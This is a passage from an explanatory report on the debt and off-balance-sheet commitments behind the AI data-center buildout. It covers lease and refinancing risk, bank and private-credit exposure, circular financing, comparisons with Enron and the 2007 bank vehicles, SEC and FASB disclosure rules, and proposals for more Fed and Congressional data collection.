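Lenders say long leases protect them. EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Blue Owl, Ares and Blackstone point to tenants' multiyear contracts, while Moody's has warned about construction delays and loans that come due between 2027 and 2029. The leases are good protection while the tenant is financially sound and the loan lasts as long as the lease. Many loans are shorter than the lease, so the developer has to refinance at whatever interest rate is available then.

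Suppose the senior loan on the invented campus comes due after three years, when the developer still owes $6.4 billion. If new lenders want 9 percent interest instead of 6 and repayment over the remaining 17 years, the yearly payments rise by about $140 million, more than the $120 million the developer was keeping. The developer would have to add its own money or default, even though the tenant had never missed a payment.

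### The banks' exposure of nearly $1 trillion

Banks tend to hold the safer debt, but they hold a lot of it. In a passage quoted by Lichtenberg, the Fed reported that the largest US bank holding companies have "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to a broad group of borrowers. According to EconoTimes, these borrowers are large technology firms, data center developers, special purpose vehicles for advanced computing, private credit vehicles, and utilities.

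Exposure is roughly what the banks would lose if every borrower failed and repaid nothing. Banks often include unused credit lines in this figure. The likely loss is much smaller. If 5 percent of the loans defaulted and the banks failed to recover 40 percent of that money, they would lose $20 billion.

In a much worse case, with 15 percent of the loans in default and half the money in those loans lost, the banks would lose $75 billion. The Fed's 2025 stress test, which estimates how large banks would fare in a severe recession, projected losses of about $550 billion at 22 banks. All of them would still have met their minimum capital requirements. However, an AI slump could coincide with a recession, and the banks would then lose the $75 billion on top of many other losses.

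The $1 trillion is not all for AI either. A loan to Amazon may pay for warehouses, and a utility that builds a power line to a data center also serves homes. Private credit funds lend to all kinds of businesses. Suppose a fund has $2 billion of loans, financed half by a bank and half by the fund's investors. If data centers account for 15 percent of the loans and all of those become worthless, the fund loses $300 million. Its investors bear the whole loss, because the fund still has $1.7 billion of assets to repay the bank's $1 billion. A count of exposures could still include that $1 billion in full.

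Spreading loans across the five kinds of borrower may still reduce risk less than it appears to. A bank could lend to the developer of a campus, the fund that holds its junior debt, and the utility that built its substation, and all three loans would partly depend on the same tenant.

In a Brookings podcast that Xu summarised, Van Nieuwerburgh gave a preliminary estimate of about $1.4 trillion in debt issued for data center structures, with banks holding $700 billion to $800 billion of it. His definition differs too much from the Fed's to compare the two figures directly. If his estimate is roughly right, banks hold about half the debt, although private credit has received more attention.

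The Fed called the banking system "sound and resilient" and noted that its annual stress test covers these exposures. On the evidence so far, the direct losses from an AI slump would probably hurt the largest banks but not threaten their survival.

### How circular financing ties contracts together

According to EconoTimes, Barr said that the large cloud companies and makers of graphics chips had invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups. This is circular financing, in which suppliers support their own customers.

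The arrangement can make several contracts fail at once. Suppose the guarantor of the invented campus is a chip designer. It has also bought $2 billion of the start-up's shares, and the start-up has ordered $5 billion of its chips. If the start-up goes bankrupt and the campus sells for $3 billion, the chip designer faces these costs:

| Contract with the start-up | Cost to the chip designer |
|---|---|
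| Shares that become worthless | $2 billion |
| Guarantee on the campus | $3 billion |
| Cancelled chip order, at a 60 percent profit margin | $3 billion in lost profit |

The total is $8 billion, although the guarantee was capped at $3 billion. The chip designer may also have ordered parts for chips that it can no longer sell. If it then invests less in other start-ups, some of them may be unable to pay their rent, and the losses spread to unrelated campuses.

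Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave and owns shares in it. In September 2025, Nvidia also agreed to buy, through early 2032, data center capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others, in a deal worth $6.3 billion, according to Chicago Booth. If demand fell, Nvidia would have to pay for CoreWeave's idle capacity while its own chip sales fell and its CoreWeave shares lost value.

PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026), published by a real estate association for pension funds, describes circular financing as a pattern in which "growth collateralizes more growth". As AI companies grow, their rising valuations help them raise money to buy more equipment. This process can reverse when growth slows.

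Still, buying shares in a customer is a safer way to support it than lending to it, because the start-up never has to repay the money. An investment of $2 billion would cover more than two years of the rent in the example. The suppliers can also afford to lose what they invest. Their $100 billion of investments is a little over half of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft bring in from operations in one quarter. Barr similarly described the investments as small for the suppliers but essential for the recipients. The recipients will eventually need paying customers to replace the money.

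The risk depends less on whether suppliers invest in the start-ups that buy from them than on how much cash those start-ups get from other sources. A start-up can survive losing a supplier's support if most of its cash comes from its own customers, but not if it pays its rent mainly with suppliers' investments. In the second case, its reported growth gives lenders little warning.

### Van Nieuwerburgh on leverage and tenants

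In a September 2026 Brookings paper, Van Nieuwerburgh argued that the new ways of financing data centers "transform rather than eliminate risk". His main concerns were how much debt each project carries and how few tenants it depends on.

A technology company that borrows to build its own campus repays the debt from the income of its whole business, while a special purpose vehicle has only the campus, the lease and any guarantee to draw on. The vehicle can still carry far more debt relative to its assets, as Hyperion's does, because lenders rely on the tenant's credit.

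A summary of a talk at Princeton BCF, the university's finance center, roughly estimates that Meta would have paid 1.2 percentage points less interest on its own bonds than Hyperion pays. On Hyperion's $27.3 billion of debt, that is about $330 million a year in extra interest. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet and has the right to leave after four years. The higher rate is some evidence that investors saw Hyperion's bonds as riskier than Meta's, although part of it may reflect the deal's complexity.

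Tenant concentration matters because loans to different developers can depend on the same company. Suppose a lender makes a $1 billion loan to each of ten campuses, and each loan has a 5 percent chance of default. If every campus has a different tenant and the defaults are unrelated, the chance that five or more loans fail is about 1 in 16,000. If five of the campuses have the same tenant and their loans default together, the chance rises to about 1 in 20, even though the average loss is the same.

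The risk depends on the tenant. Van Nieuwerburgh noted that AI developers often get their data centers through the large cloud companies. If Microsoft rents a campus and resells the capacity to OpenAI, Microsoft owes the rent even if OpenAI cannot pay, so the campus developer's lenders have good protection. Lenders have much less protection when the tenant is a small cloud company. PREA Quarterly singled out CoreWeave, which it described as borrowing at 14 to 17 percent and relying heavily on two customers.

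Aaron Klein, a Brookings economist, asked Van Nieuwerburgh on the podcast whether the vehicles resembled those that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had set up structured investment vehicles that used short-term loans to buy long-term mortgage securities. When lenders refused to renew the loans, the vehicles collapsed. Van Nieuwerburgh saw some similarity but pointed out that most data center projects, like Hyperion, match long-term debt with long-term assets, so their lenders cannot suddenly demand repayment.

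That difference makes a sudden run on Hyperion's debt unlikely. It is less reassuring for the loans that Moody's says will come due by 2029, or for projects where the chips wear out before the debt is repaid. Van Nieuwerburgh did not call the boom a bubble and thought it too early to say it threatened the whole financial system. He could not tell whether a slump would resemble 2001, when share prices collapsed but banks were largely unharmed, or 2008, when losses at banks cut off credit to the rest of the economy.

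### Large companies as a buffer

The Fed thought the large technology companies might absorb losses that would otherwise fall on weaker firms and their lenders. In the example of the invented campus, the guarantor does this by paying $3 billion to the senior lenders. This probably makes the financial system safer, because a technology company has no depositors who might withdraw their money and can cover the loss with profits from its other businesses. A highly leveraged fund with the same loss might have to sell assets or close.

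But the Fed also warned that the large companies' exposure to a downturn may be much greater than their recorded liabilities. If the chip designer in the example had recorded a $0.2 billion liability for its guarantee, its total cost of $8 billion would be 40 times that amount. Shareholders who looked only at the balance sheet would have had little reason to expect a cost that large.

A guarantor's shareholders bear any loss it absorbs. How much protection the developer and its lenders get depends on the contract. A large company with a 15-year lease must keep paying even if it has too much capacity. If it has a five-year lease and has given no guarantee, it can leave after five years, and the developer and its lenders bear any fall in the data center campus's value. Large companies can therefore pass some losses to investors who thought they were lending against a strong tenant.

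Many of the weakest projects have no large company backing them. Guarantees by the seven companies totaled $115 billion in mid-2026, about a tenth of the more than $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing. Large companies' own bonds and leases support much of the rest, but repayment of loans to small cloud companies often depends on the borrower alone.

### How a sell-off could spread the losses

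Barr said that the debt behind the boom was still limited and that the largest banks had strong capital. He was more worried that investors would sell heavily if they could not tell who had suffered the losses.

Suppose ten funds each have $1 billion of assets, and one of them loses $500 million on a data center. If investors know which fund it is, they sell that fund's shares and keep the others. If they don't know, each fund has a 1 in 10 chance of being the one that lost half its assets. Investors may withdraw from all ten, and the nine healthy funds then have to sell good assets to pay them. Those sales push prices down, so funds with no connection to data centers lose money too.

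Hedge funds could make the fall steeper because many of them invest with borrowed money. Suppose a hedge fund has $1 billion from its investors and borrows $4 billion to buy $5 billion of shares. If the shares fall 10 percent, the fund still owes $4 billion, and its investors' money has shrunk to $500 million. To return to five dollars of shares for each dollar of investors' money, it must sell $2 billion of shares. Other funds in the same position would be selling too. According to 第一财经, hedge fund leverage is at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, and a small number of funds account for much of it. Barr advised banks to keep watching their exposure to trading partners with large AI positions.

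Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, raised similar concerns three days before the November report. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026) reports that she thought disappointing returns on AI could cause a large fall in share prices. She also said complex financing made it harder to judge whether a trading partner could pay what it owed.

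Shareholders would probably lose the most money. A 10 percent fall in the shares of a company worth $3 trillion costs its owners $300 billion, more than all the guarantees at the seven companies, even counting Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio. Losses on shares do not cause defaults the way losses on debt can, unless shareholders borrowed to buy the shares. But households that feel poorer spend less, and companies with falling share prices may invest less. Barr said disappointing returns could slow economic growth in both ways.

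### What market professionals told the Fed

Each of the Fed's *Financial Stability Reports* includes a survey of people who work in financial markets. In September and October 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked 23 contacts at broker-dealers, banks, investment funds and advisory firms which shocks they considered most important for the next 12 to 18 months. AI was the most common answer, and the share of contacts naming it has risen quickly.

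| Survey | Contacts who named AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 7 of 23 | 30 percent |
| Spring 2026 | 10 of 20 | 50 percent |
| Autumn 2026 | 20 of 23 | 87 percent |

ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2025) gives the number of contacts for autumn 2025, and the count of seven is calculated from the published percentage. In the latest survey, the next most common answer was a broad fall in the prices of risky assets, cited by 12 contacts (52 percent).

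With so few contacts, one answer changes the result by about four percentage points. Even so, the increase since spring is probably too large to be chance. If the contacts had been random samples and opinion had not changed, a difference this big would occur only about 2 percent of the time. But the Fed chose the contacts for their knowledge of markets, so they do not represent investors in general. The Fed also said the answers do not represent its views or those of the New York Fed.

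The 87 percent of survey contacts who named AI as a risk did so for several reasons, so the figure does not measure concern about the $3 trillion. Reuters lists cyberattacks, complex financing, and an earnings slowdown that might drag down the stock market. Someone who feared only AI-assisted hacking would count the same as someone who feared defaults on data center loans. The survey also does not give a probability. A contact could think a crash had a 5 percent chance and still name it as one of the most important risks.

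The survey does show that concern about AI has become common among people whose firms lend to and trade with the industry. If these firms acted on that concern together, developers could have trouble replacing their loans, even if no tenant had defaulted. Bond prices suggest that they had not done so by the autumn. According to 第一财经, the extra interest on investment-grade corporate bonds had changed little since the spring report, and the extra interest on high-yield bonds had risen only slightly.

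## Accounting rules, disclosure and supervision

Several analysts have used public filings to estimate how much the seven companies have promised to pay. The filings contain much less detail on when the payments fall due, which suppliers and landlords will receive them, and who has lent money against the contracts.

### The rules after Enron

Before 2003, a company could generally keep a special purpose vehicle off its balance sheet if an independent investor controlled the vehicle and put in equity worth at least 3 percent of its assets. The company could guarantee the debt that paid for the other 97 percent. Enron used such vehicles to borrow and to keep losses out of its accounts, and some didn't meet even these conditions. One of them, Chewco, had too little independent equity because Enron had put up cash to secure part of the equity. Enron's bankruptcy examiner later concluded that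 the company should have reported $22.1 billion of debt at the end of 2000 instead of $10.2 billion.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under that law, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies publish, adopted rules in 2003 requiring companies to explain their off-balance-sheet arrangements in a separate section of their reports. Large companies also had to include a table of contractual obligations in their annual reports.

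The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) replaced the 3 percent test in the same year. Under the new test, if an entity had too little equity to support itself, the company that bore most of its expected losses had to consolidate it. In 2009, after the financial crisis, FASB replaced that test with the current one, which also depends on who has power over the entity's main activities. FASB also ended an exemption that banks had used for many of their securitisation vehicles. When the 2009 rules took effect in January 2010, Citigroup alone added about $137 billion of assets to its balance sheet.

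The borrowing vehicle for Meta's Hyperion campus raised about 8 percent of its money as equity, so it would have easily cleared the old 3 percent threshold. Under the 2003 test, Meta might well have had to consolidate the venture, because Meta's guarantee covers most of the possible fall in value. The 2009 test was stricter for banks, but it also introduced the power criterion that Meta's accounting depends on.

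The accounting rules for leases took longer to fix. In 2005 the SEC's staff estimated that American listed companies owed about $1.25 trillion, undiscounted, on operating leases that their balance sheets left out. That is about $2 trillion in today's prices. Such leases stayed off balance sheets until listed companies began to apply the new standard in 2019. The seven companies alone already have about $1 trillion of leases that have not yet started, about half the inflation-adjusted 2005 total.

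For a lease that has started, a company must publish the payments due in each of the next five years and the total due after that. For leases that have not started, the standard requires only general information about the significant ones, so most of the seven give a single total and a range of start dates.

### The table the SEC dropped in 2020

The table of contractual obligations had rows for debt, leases, purchase obligations and other long-term liabilities, and columns for the amounts due within one year, in one to three years, in three to five years, and after five years. The SEC eliminated the table in November 2020, along with the separate section on off-balance-sheet arrangements.

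According to the National Law Review, the SEC reasoned that investors would lose no material information because the table overlapped with the financial statements. Two of the five commissioners, Allison Herren Lee and Caroline Crenshaw, voted against the changes. In their dissent, quoted in Strategic Finance's *SEC Makes Significant 10-K/20-F Reporting Changes*, they wrote that the table "provides investors with critical insight into supply chain and risk management."

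Companies must still discuss their material cash requirements, both for the next 12 months and beyond, as Deloitte's *SEC Modernizes MD&A and Related Financial Disclosure Requirements* explains. They must also discuss important commitments to entities they do not consolidate, even when their balance sheets show no obligation, according to KMK Law's *More Disclosure Modernization*. The 2020 change therefore let companies choose how to present the amounts, but did not permit them to keep large commitments secret.

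The SEC's argument about overlap is strongest for debt and for leases that have started, because the notes to the accounts include payment schedules for both. It is weakest for purchase contracts, which make up most of the $3 trillion, because accounting rules require a five-year schedule for only some of them. These are chiefly long-term contracts that helped a supplier finance the facility that will fill the order, which usually excludes an ordinary order for servers.

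Alphabet had $811.0 billion in purchase commitments in June 2026, of which it classed $200.7 billion as short-term. Its accounts don't show how much of the remaining $610.3 billion falls due in each later year. If Alphabet pays that amount evenly from mid-2027 to the end of 2030, the cost is about $174 billion a year. If three-quarters of it falls due in the first two years, the cost in those years is about $229 billion a year, well above the roughly $190 billion a year that Alphabet's operations now bring in. The old table would have separated those two years from the rest.

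Even so, bringing the table back would not have produced the Fed's total. The table had no row for guarantees, and companies had to publish it only once a year. Alphabet's latest table would have shown its commitments as of December 2025, before most of their growth.

### Enron, the bank vehicles of 2007 and today's data centers

Critics often compare the AI companies' financing with Enron's partnerships or the vehicles that banks set up before the 2008 crisis, but these comparisons fit some features of the financing much better than others.

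| | Enron, 2001 | Bank vehicles, 2007 | Data center financing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Notes too vague to reveal the debts | Often one total for many vehicles | Totals and main terms, but few payment schedules |
| Control | Enron's finance chief ran some partnerships | The bank usually managed the assets | Outside investors own most vehicles, though the tenant may run the site |
| Funding | Often notes of several years, some with early repayment triggers | Largely debt due within days or months | Often bonds as long as the lease, but some shorter loans |
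| Guarantor | Enron, partly with its own shares | The bank, by contract or by choice | A large technology company, usually up to a cap |

Disclosure is the clearest difference from Enron, because nobody could have rebuilt Enron's debts from its filings as Leung rebuilt Nikkei's total.

The conflicts of interest were also worse at Enron. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, managed partnerships that traded with the company and earned at least $30 million from them. At Hyperion, Blue Owl's funds are a separate investor with their own money at risk, so they have reason to bargain hard with Meta. Meta's auditor also drew public attention to the judgment that keeps the venture off its balance sheet.

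The bank vehicles failed mainly because they relied on commercial paper, debt that borrowers usually have to replace within a few months. When investors stopped buying it in August 2007, the vehicles had to sell assets or turn to their banks. Hyperion's long-term bonds do not carry this risk, but developers with loans due between 2027 and 2029 face a milder form of it.

Longer-term debt can also come due suddenly. When rating agencies downgraded Enron in November 2001, a $690 million note became payable within weeks. Outsiders cannot tell how many loan contracts for today's projects contain similar triggers, because most of those contracts are private.

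Today's arrangements most resemble the earlier ones in their guarantees. Enron backed some of its vehicles with its own shares, so its support shrank as its share price fell. Nvidia and Broadcom have promised cash, which is better, but a slump that triggered the guarantees would also reduce the cash they earn.

The banks' experience also suggests that a cap may not limit losses in practice. In December 2007, Citigroup took on about $49 billion of assets from its structured investment vehicles, partly to protect its reputation, although it had no contractual duty to rescue them. A technology company that wants to finance more data centers might likewise pay more than its contracts require, because developers and lenders might otherwise be less willing to work with it again.

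*Checking One's Assumptions* (2026), by the rating agency Egan-Jones, argues that Enron and the telecom company WorldCom failed because their businesses were weak, and that off-balance-sheet financing was a symptom of that weakness. WorldCom is a poor example, since its fraud consisted mainly of recording running costs as investment. But the argument is convincing for Enron, and it suggests that cash flow is a better guide to the safety of companies with AI commitments than the legal form of those commitments.

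### Senator Warren's letter and bill

Congress created two bodies in 2010 to help regulators see risks that span the financial system. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) brings the main regulators together under the Treasury secretary. The Office of Financial Research (OFR), part of the Treasury, collects and studies data for the council and can compel financial companies to provide that data.

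On 22 January 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and three other senators asked the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, for a formal FSOC investigation of AI-related debt. Their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), called for the OFR to compel data for the investigation from banks, insurers, private credit funds and others. It asked Bessent to confirm by 13 February that the investigation had begun.

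The senators' best argument was that much of the money would come from private credit funds, which regulators know less about than they do about banks. They cited projections that these funds would supply about $800 billion for data centers over two years, roughly half of the outside financing the industry needed.

Other parts of the letter have held up less well. It warned that AI companies might bring in only $60 billion in revenue in 2025, far too little to repay their debts. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue. The letter also accused Meta of using Hyperion to conceal its true financial condition, although Meta had disclosed the venture and the guarantee.

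According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream* (2026), the Treasury never confirmed that it would investigate. On 10 June Warren and Richard Blumenthal, who had also signed the letter, introduced the *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026), which would require the data collection.

The *AI Bubble Transparency Act* would give the OFR 180 days to order financial companies to report their loans to and investments in companies that make AI or supply its chips and data centers. For each loan or other debt, they would report the borrower, amount, interest rate, term and collateral, as well as the borrower's total liabilities, "including those held off-balance sheet." Within a year of the bill becoming law, FSOC would have to publish its findings, and the OFR would have to send the unredacted data to the leaders of two congressional committees.

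The bill's data would show how much of the riskier debt each kind of investor holds, which is the largest gap in the Fed's findings. FSOC could see, for example, whether one insurer had lent to ten campuses with the same tenant. It would learn less about purchase contracts between technology companies, such as chip orders, because these are not loans or investments by financial companies.

The bill would also let the OFR exempt small firms and any financial company with less than $500 million of exposure. If a hundred funds with $400 million each were exempt, the data could omit $40 billion. That gap is acceptable if it spares small lenders the work of reporting, provided that no single tenant accounts for most of the $40 billion.

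If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and the senators will have to reintroduce it. The OFR could begin without a new law, however, because the bill relies on the OFR's existing power to compel data.

### The Fed's work on private credit

Meanwhile, the Fed is improving its own figures. Its quarterly *Financial Accounts of the United States* show what each part of the economy owns and owes. *Introducing Private Credit into the Financial Accounts of the United States* (Stefanescu, 2026), a Fed note published in October 2026, discusses adding private credit to these tables. The *Financial Accounts* include a preview of the new tables, with separate lines for private credit loans to corporations, other businesses and financial firms.

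Estimates of the private credit market's size still vary widely. Fed research published on 9 November put the assets of private credit vehicles at about $1.9 trillion at the end of 2025, roughly eight times the $240 billion of 2012, according to EconoTimes' *US private credit vehicles grow to $1.9 trillion in assets, Fed says* (2026). OFR's *Measuring Counterparty Exposures* put the market at more than $1.6 trillion a year earlier. In August, Reuters used an estimate of $1.3 trillion. The estimates differ partly because they cover different dates and funds.

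The data also arrive late. The Federal Reserve (2026) published a chart on 11 August 2026 that relied partly on commercial providers such as PitchBook and Preqin, and its figures for private debt funds ended in September 2025. Microsoft's unstarted leases grew by two-thirds in one quarter of 2026, so figures almost a year old can miss much of the buildout.

The New York and Dallas Feds planned a pilot survey of private lenders for late 2026, with results due in early 2027. Ghosh (2026) noted in *Two regional Fed banks to launch pilot survey of private credit market* that regulators cannot force this largely unregulated industry to disclose information. The survey will sort borrowers by annual earnings, which suits ordinary businesses better than data centers. A $10 billion campus under construction has no earnings yet, so the survey could group it with small companies.

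Neither project is designed to single out AI. A loan to a data center developer and a loan to a chain of dental clinics could appear on the same line of the national accounts. The new tables will show how fast private credit is growing and which sectors borrow it, but the Fed would still need details of individual loans to find out how much of that credit depends on OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Warsh's scenarios

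Warsh outlined the Board staff's AI scenarios at a conference in San Francisco on 16 November. Stan (2026), in *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*, describes three:

- AI raises productivity, workers and owners share the gains, and the economy stays close to full employment.
- Growth is also strong, but AI replaces many workers and unemployment rises.
- AI disappoints after heavy investment. Share prices fall, the economy slows, and it later recovers without the productivity gains.

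Warsh called the AI scenarios "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). He added that another outcome would probably prove more accurate. Still, he spent more time on AI's downsides than in his earlier speeches, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026).

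The disappointment scenario is the relevant one for the $3 trillion. Warsh described its effects on share prices, growth and jobs, but not missed rent or claims on guarantees. To include those losses, the Fed's staff would need to know which lenders and guarantors back each project, and the Fed lacks this information. If AI revenue fell by half and ten large tenants defaulted, banks' losses could be small or much larger, depending on whether Alphabet and Nvidia had guaranteed most of the rent.

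### Whether to require more disclosure

The Fed supervises banks but has no power over what Microsoft or Nvidia publishes. The SEC and FASB set those disclosure rules, and their recent initiatives concern other parts of the accounts. A FASB rule that applies to fiscal years starting after 15 December 2026 will make companies break down their main expenses, including depreciation. It should help investors judge how quickly companies are writing off their chips, but it does not cover undelivered orders or leases that have not started.

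The SEC has considered having companies report every six months instead of every quarter, a change that President Trump called for in September 2025 and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, supported. Under such a rule, Meta could have waited until early 2027 to disclose that its unstarted leases grew by $77 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Supporters of more disclosure want to know, before a slump begins, who would lose money in one. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* that the Fed needs better data on where debt and potential losses sit, and better models of how losses would spread. Gomes does not want the Fed to slow AI investment and warns that raising interest rates too far could deprive the country of lasting productivity gains. Better data would let regulators deal with a risky lender directly, without making borrowing more expensive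 for everyone.

Opponents reply that the information already exists. According to Octus, a white paper by MFA, a trade group for investment funds, points out that private lenders report to state regulators, business development companies publish their holdings every quarter, and insurers file accounts. These filings do exist, but they are scattered and vary in how much they disclose. For example, a public notice that a lender has a claim on a developer's equipment need not give the size of the loan. Private debt funds, which hold about half of the $1.9 trillion, do not have to publish their holdings as business development companies do.

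Cost is a better objection to a new rule for listed companies. The SEC meant its 2020 changes to reduce costs, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Adopts Changes to Streamline and Modernize Financial and MD&A Disclosures*. If the SEC restored the table for all of them, thousands of companies with ordinary leases and small orders would have to prepare it, and their investors would learn little. The SEC could avoid most of that cost by requiring the table only from companies whose commitments are large relative to their assets.

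Companies might also object that a detailed schedule would reveal their plans to suppliers and rivals. A memory maker that knew how much Alphabet had to buy in 2028 could hold out for a higher price. But Nvidia already publishes its supply commitments by year, and Amazon does the same for leases that have not yet started. Naming each supplier and price would be much more sensitive, and investors do not need those details to see whether a company can pay its bills in a given year.

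Disclosing more figures can also mislead readers. Newspapers turned the companies' existing disclosures into headlines about $3 trillion of hidden debt, and a new table of undiscounted payments could lead to more such headlines. A schedule by year would reduce this problem, because readers could compare each year's payments with that year's cash flow instead of comparing two decades of rent with today's debt.
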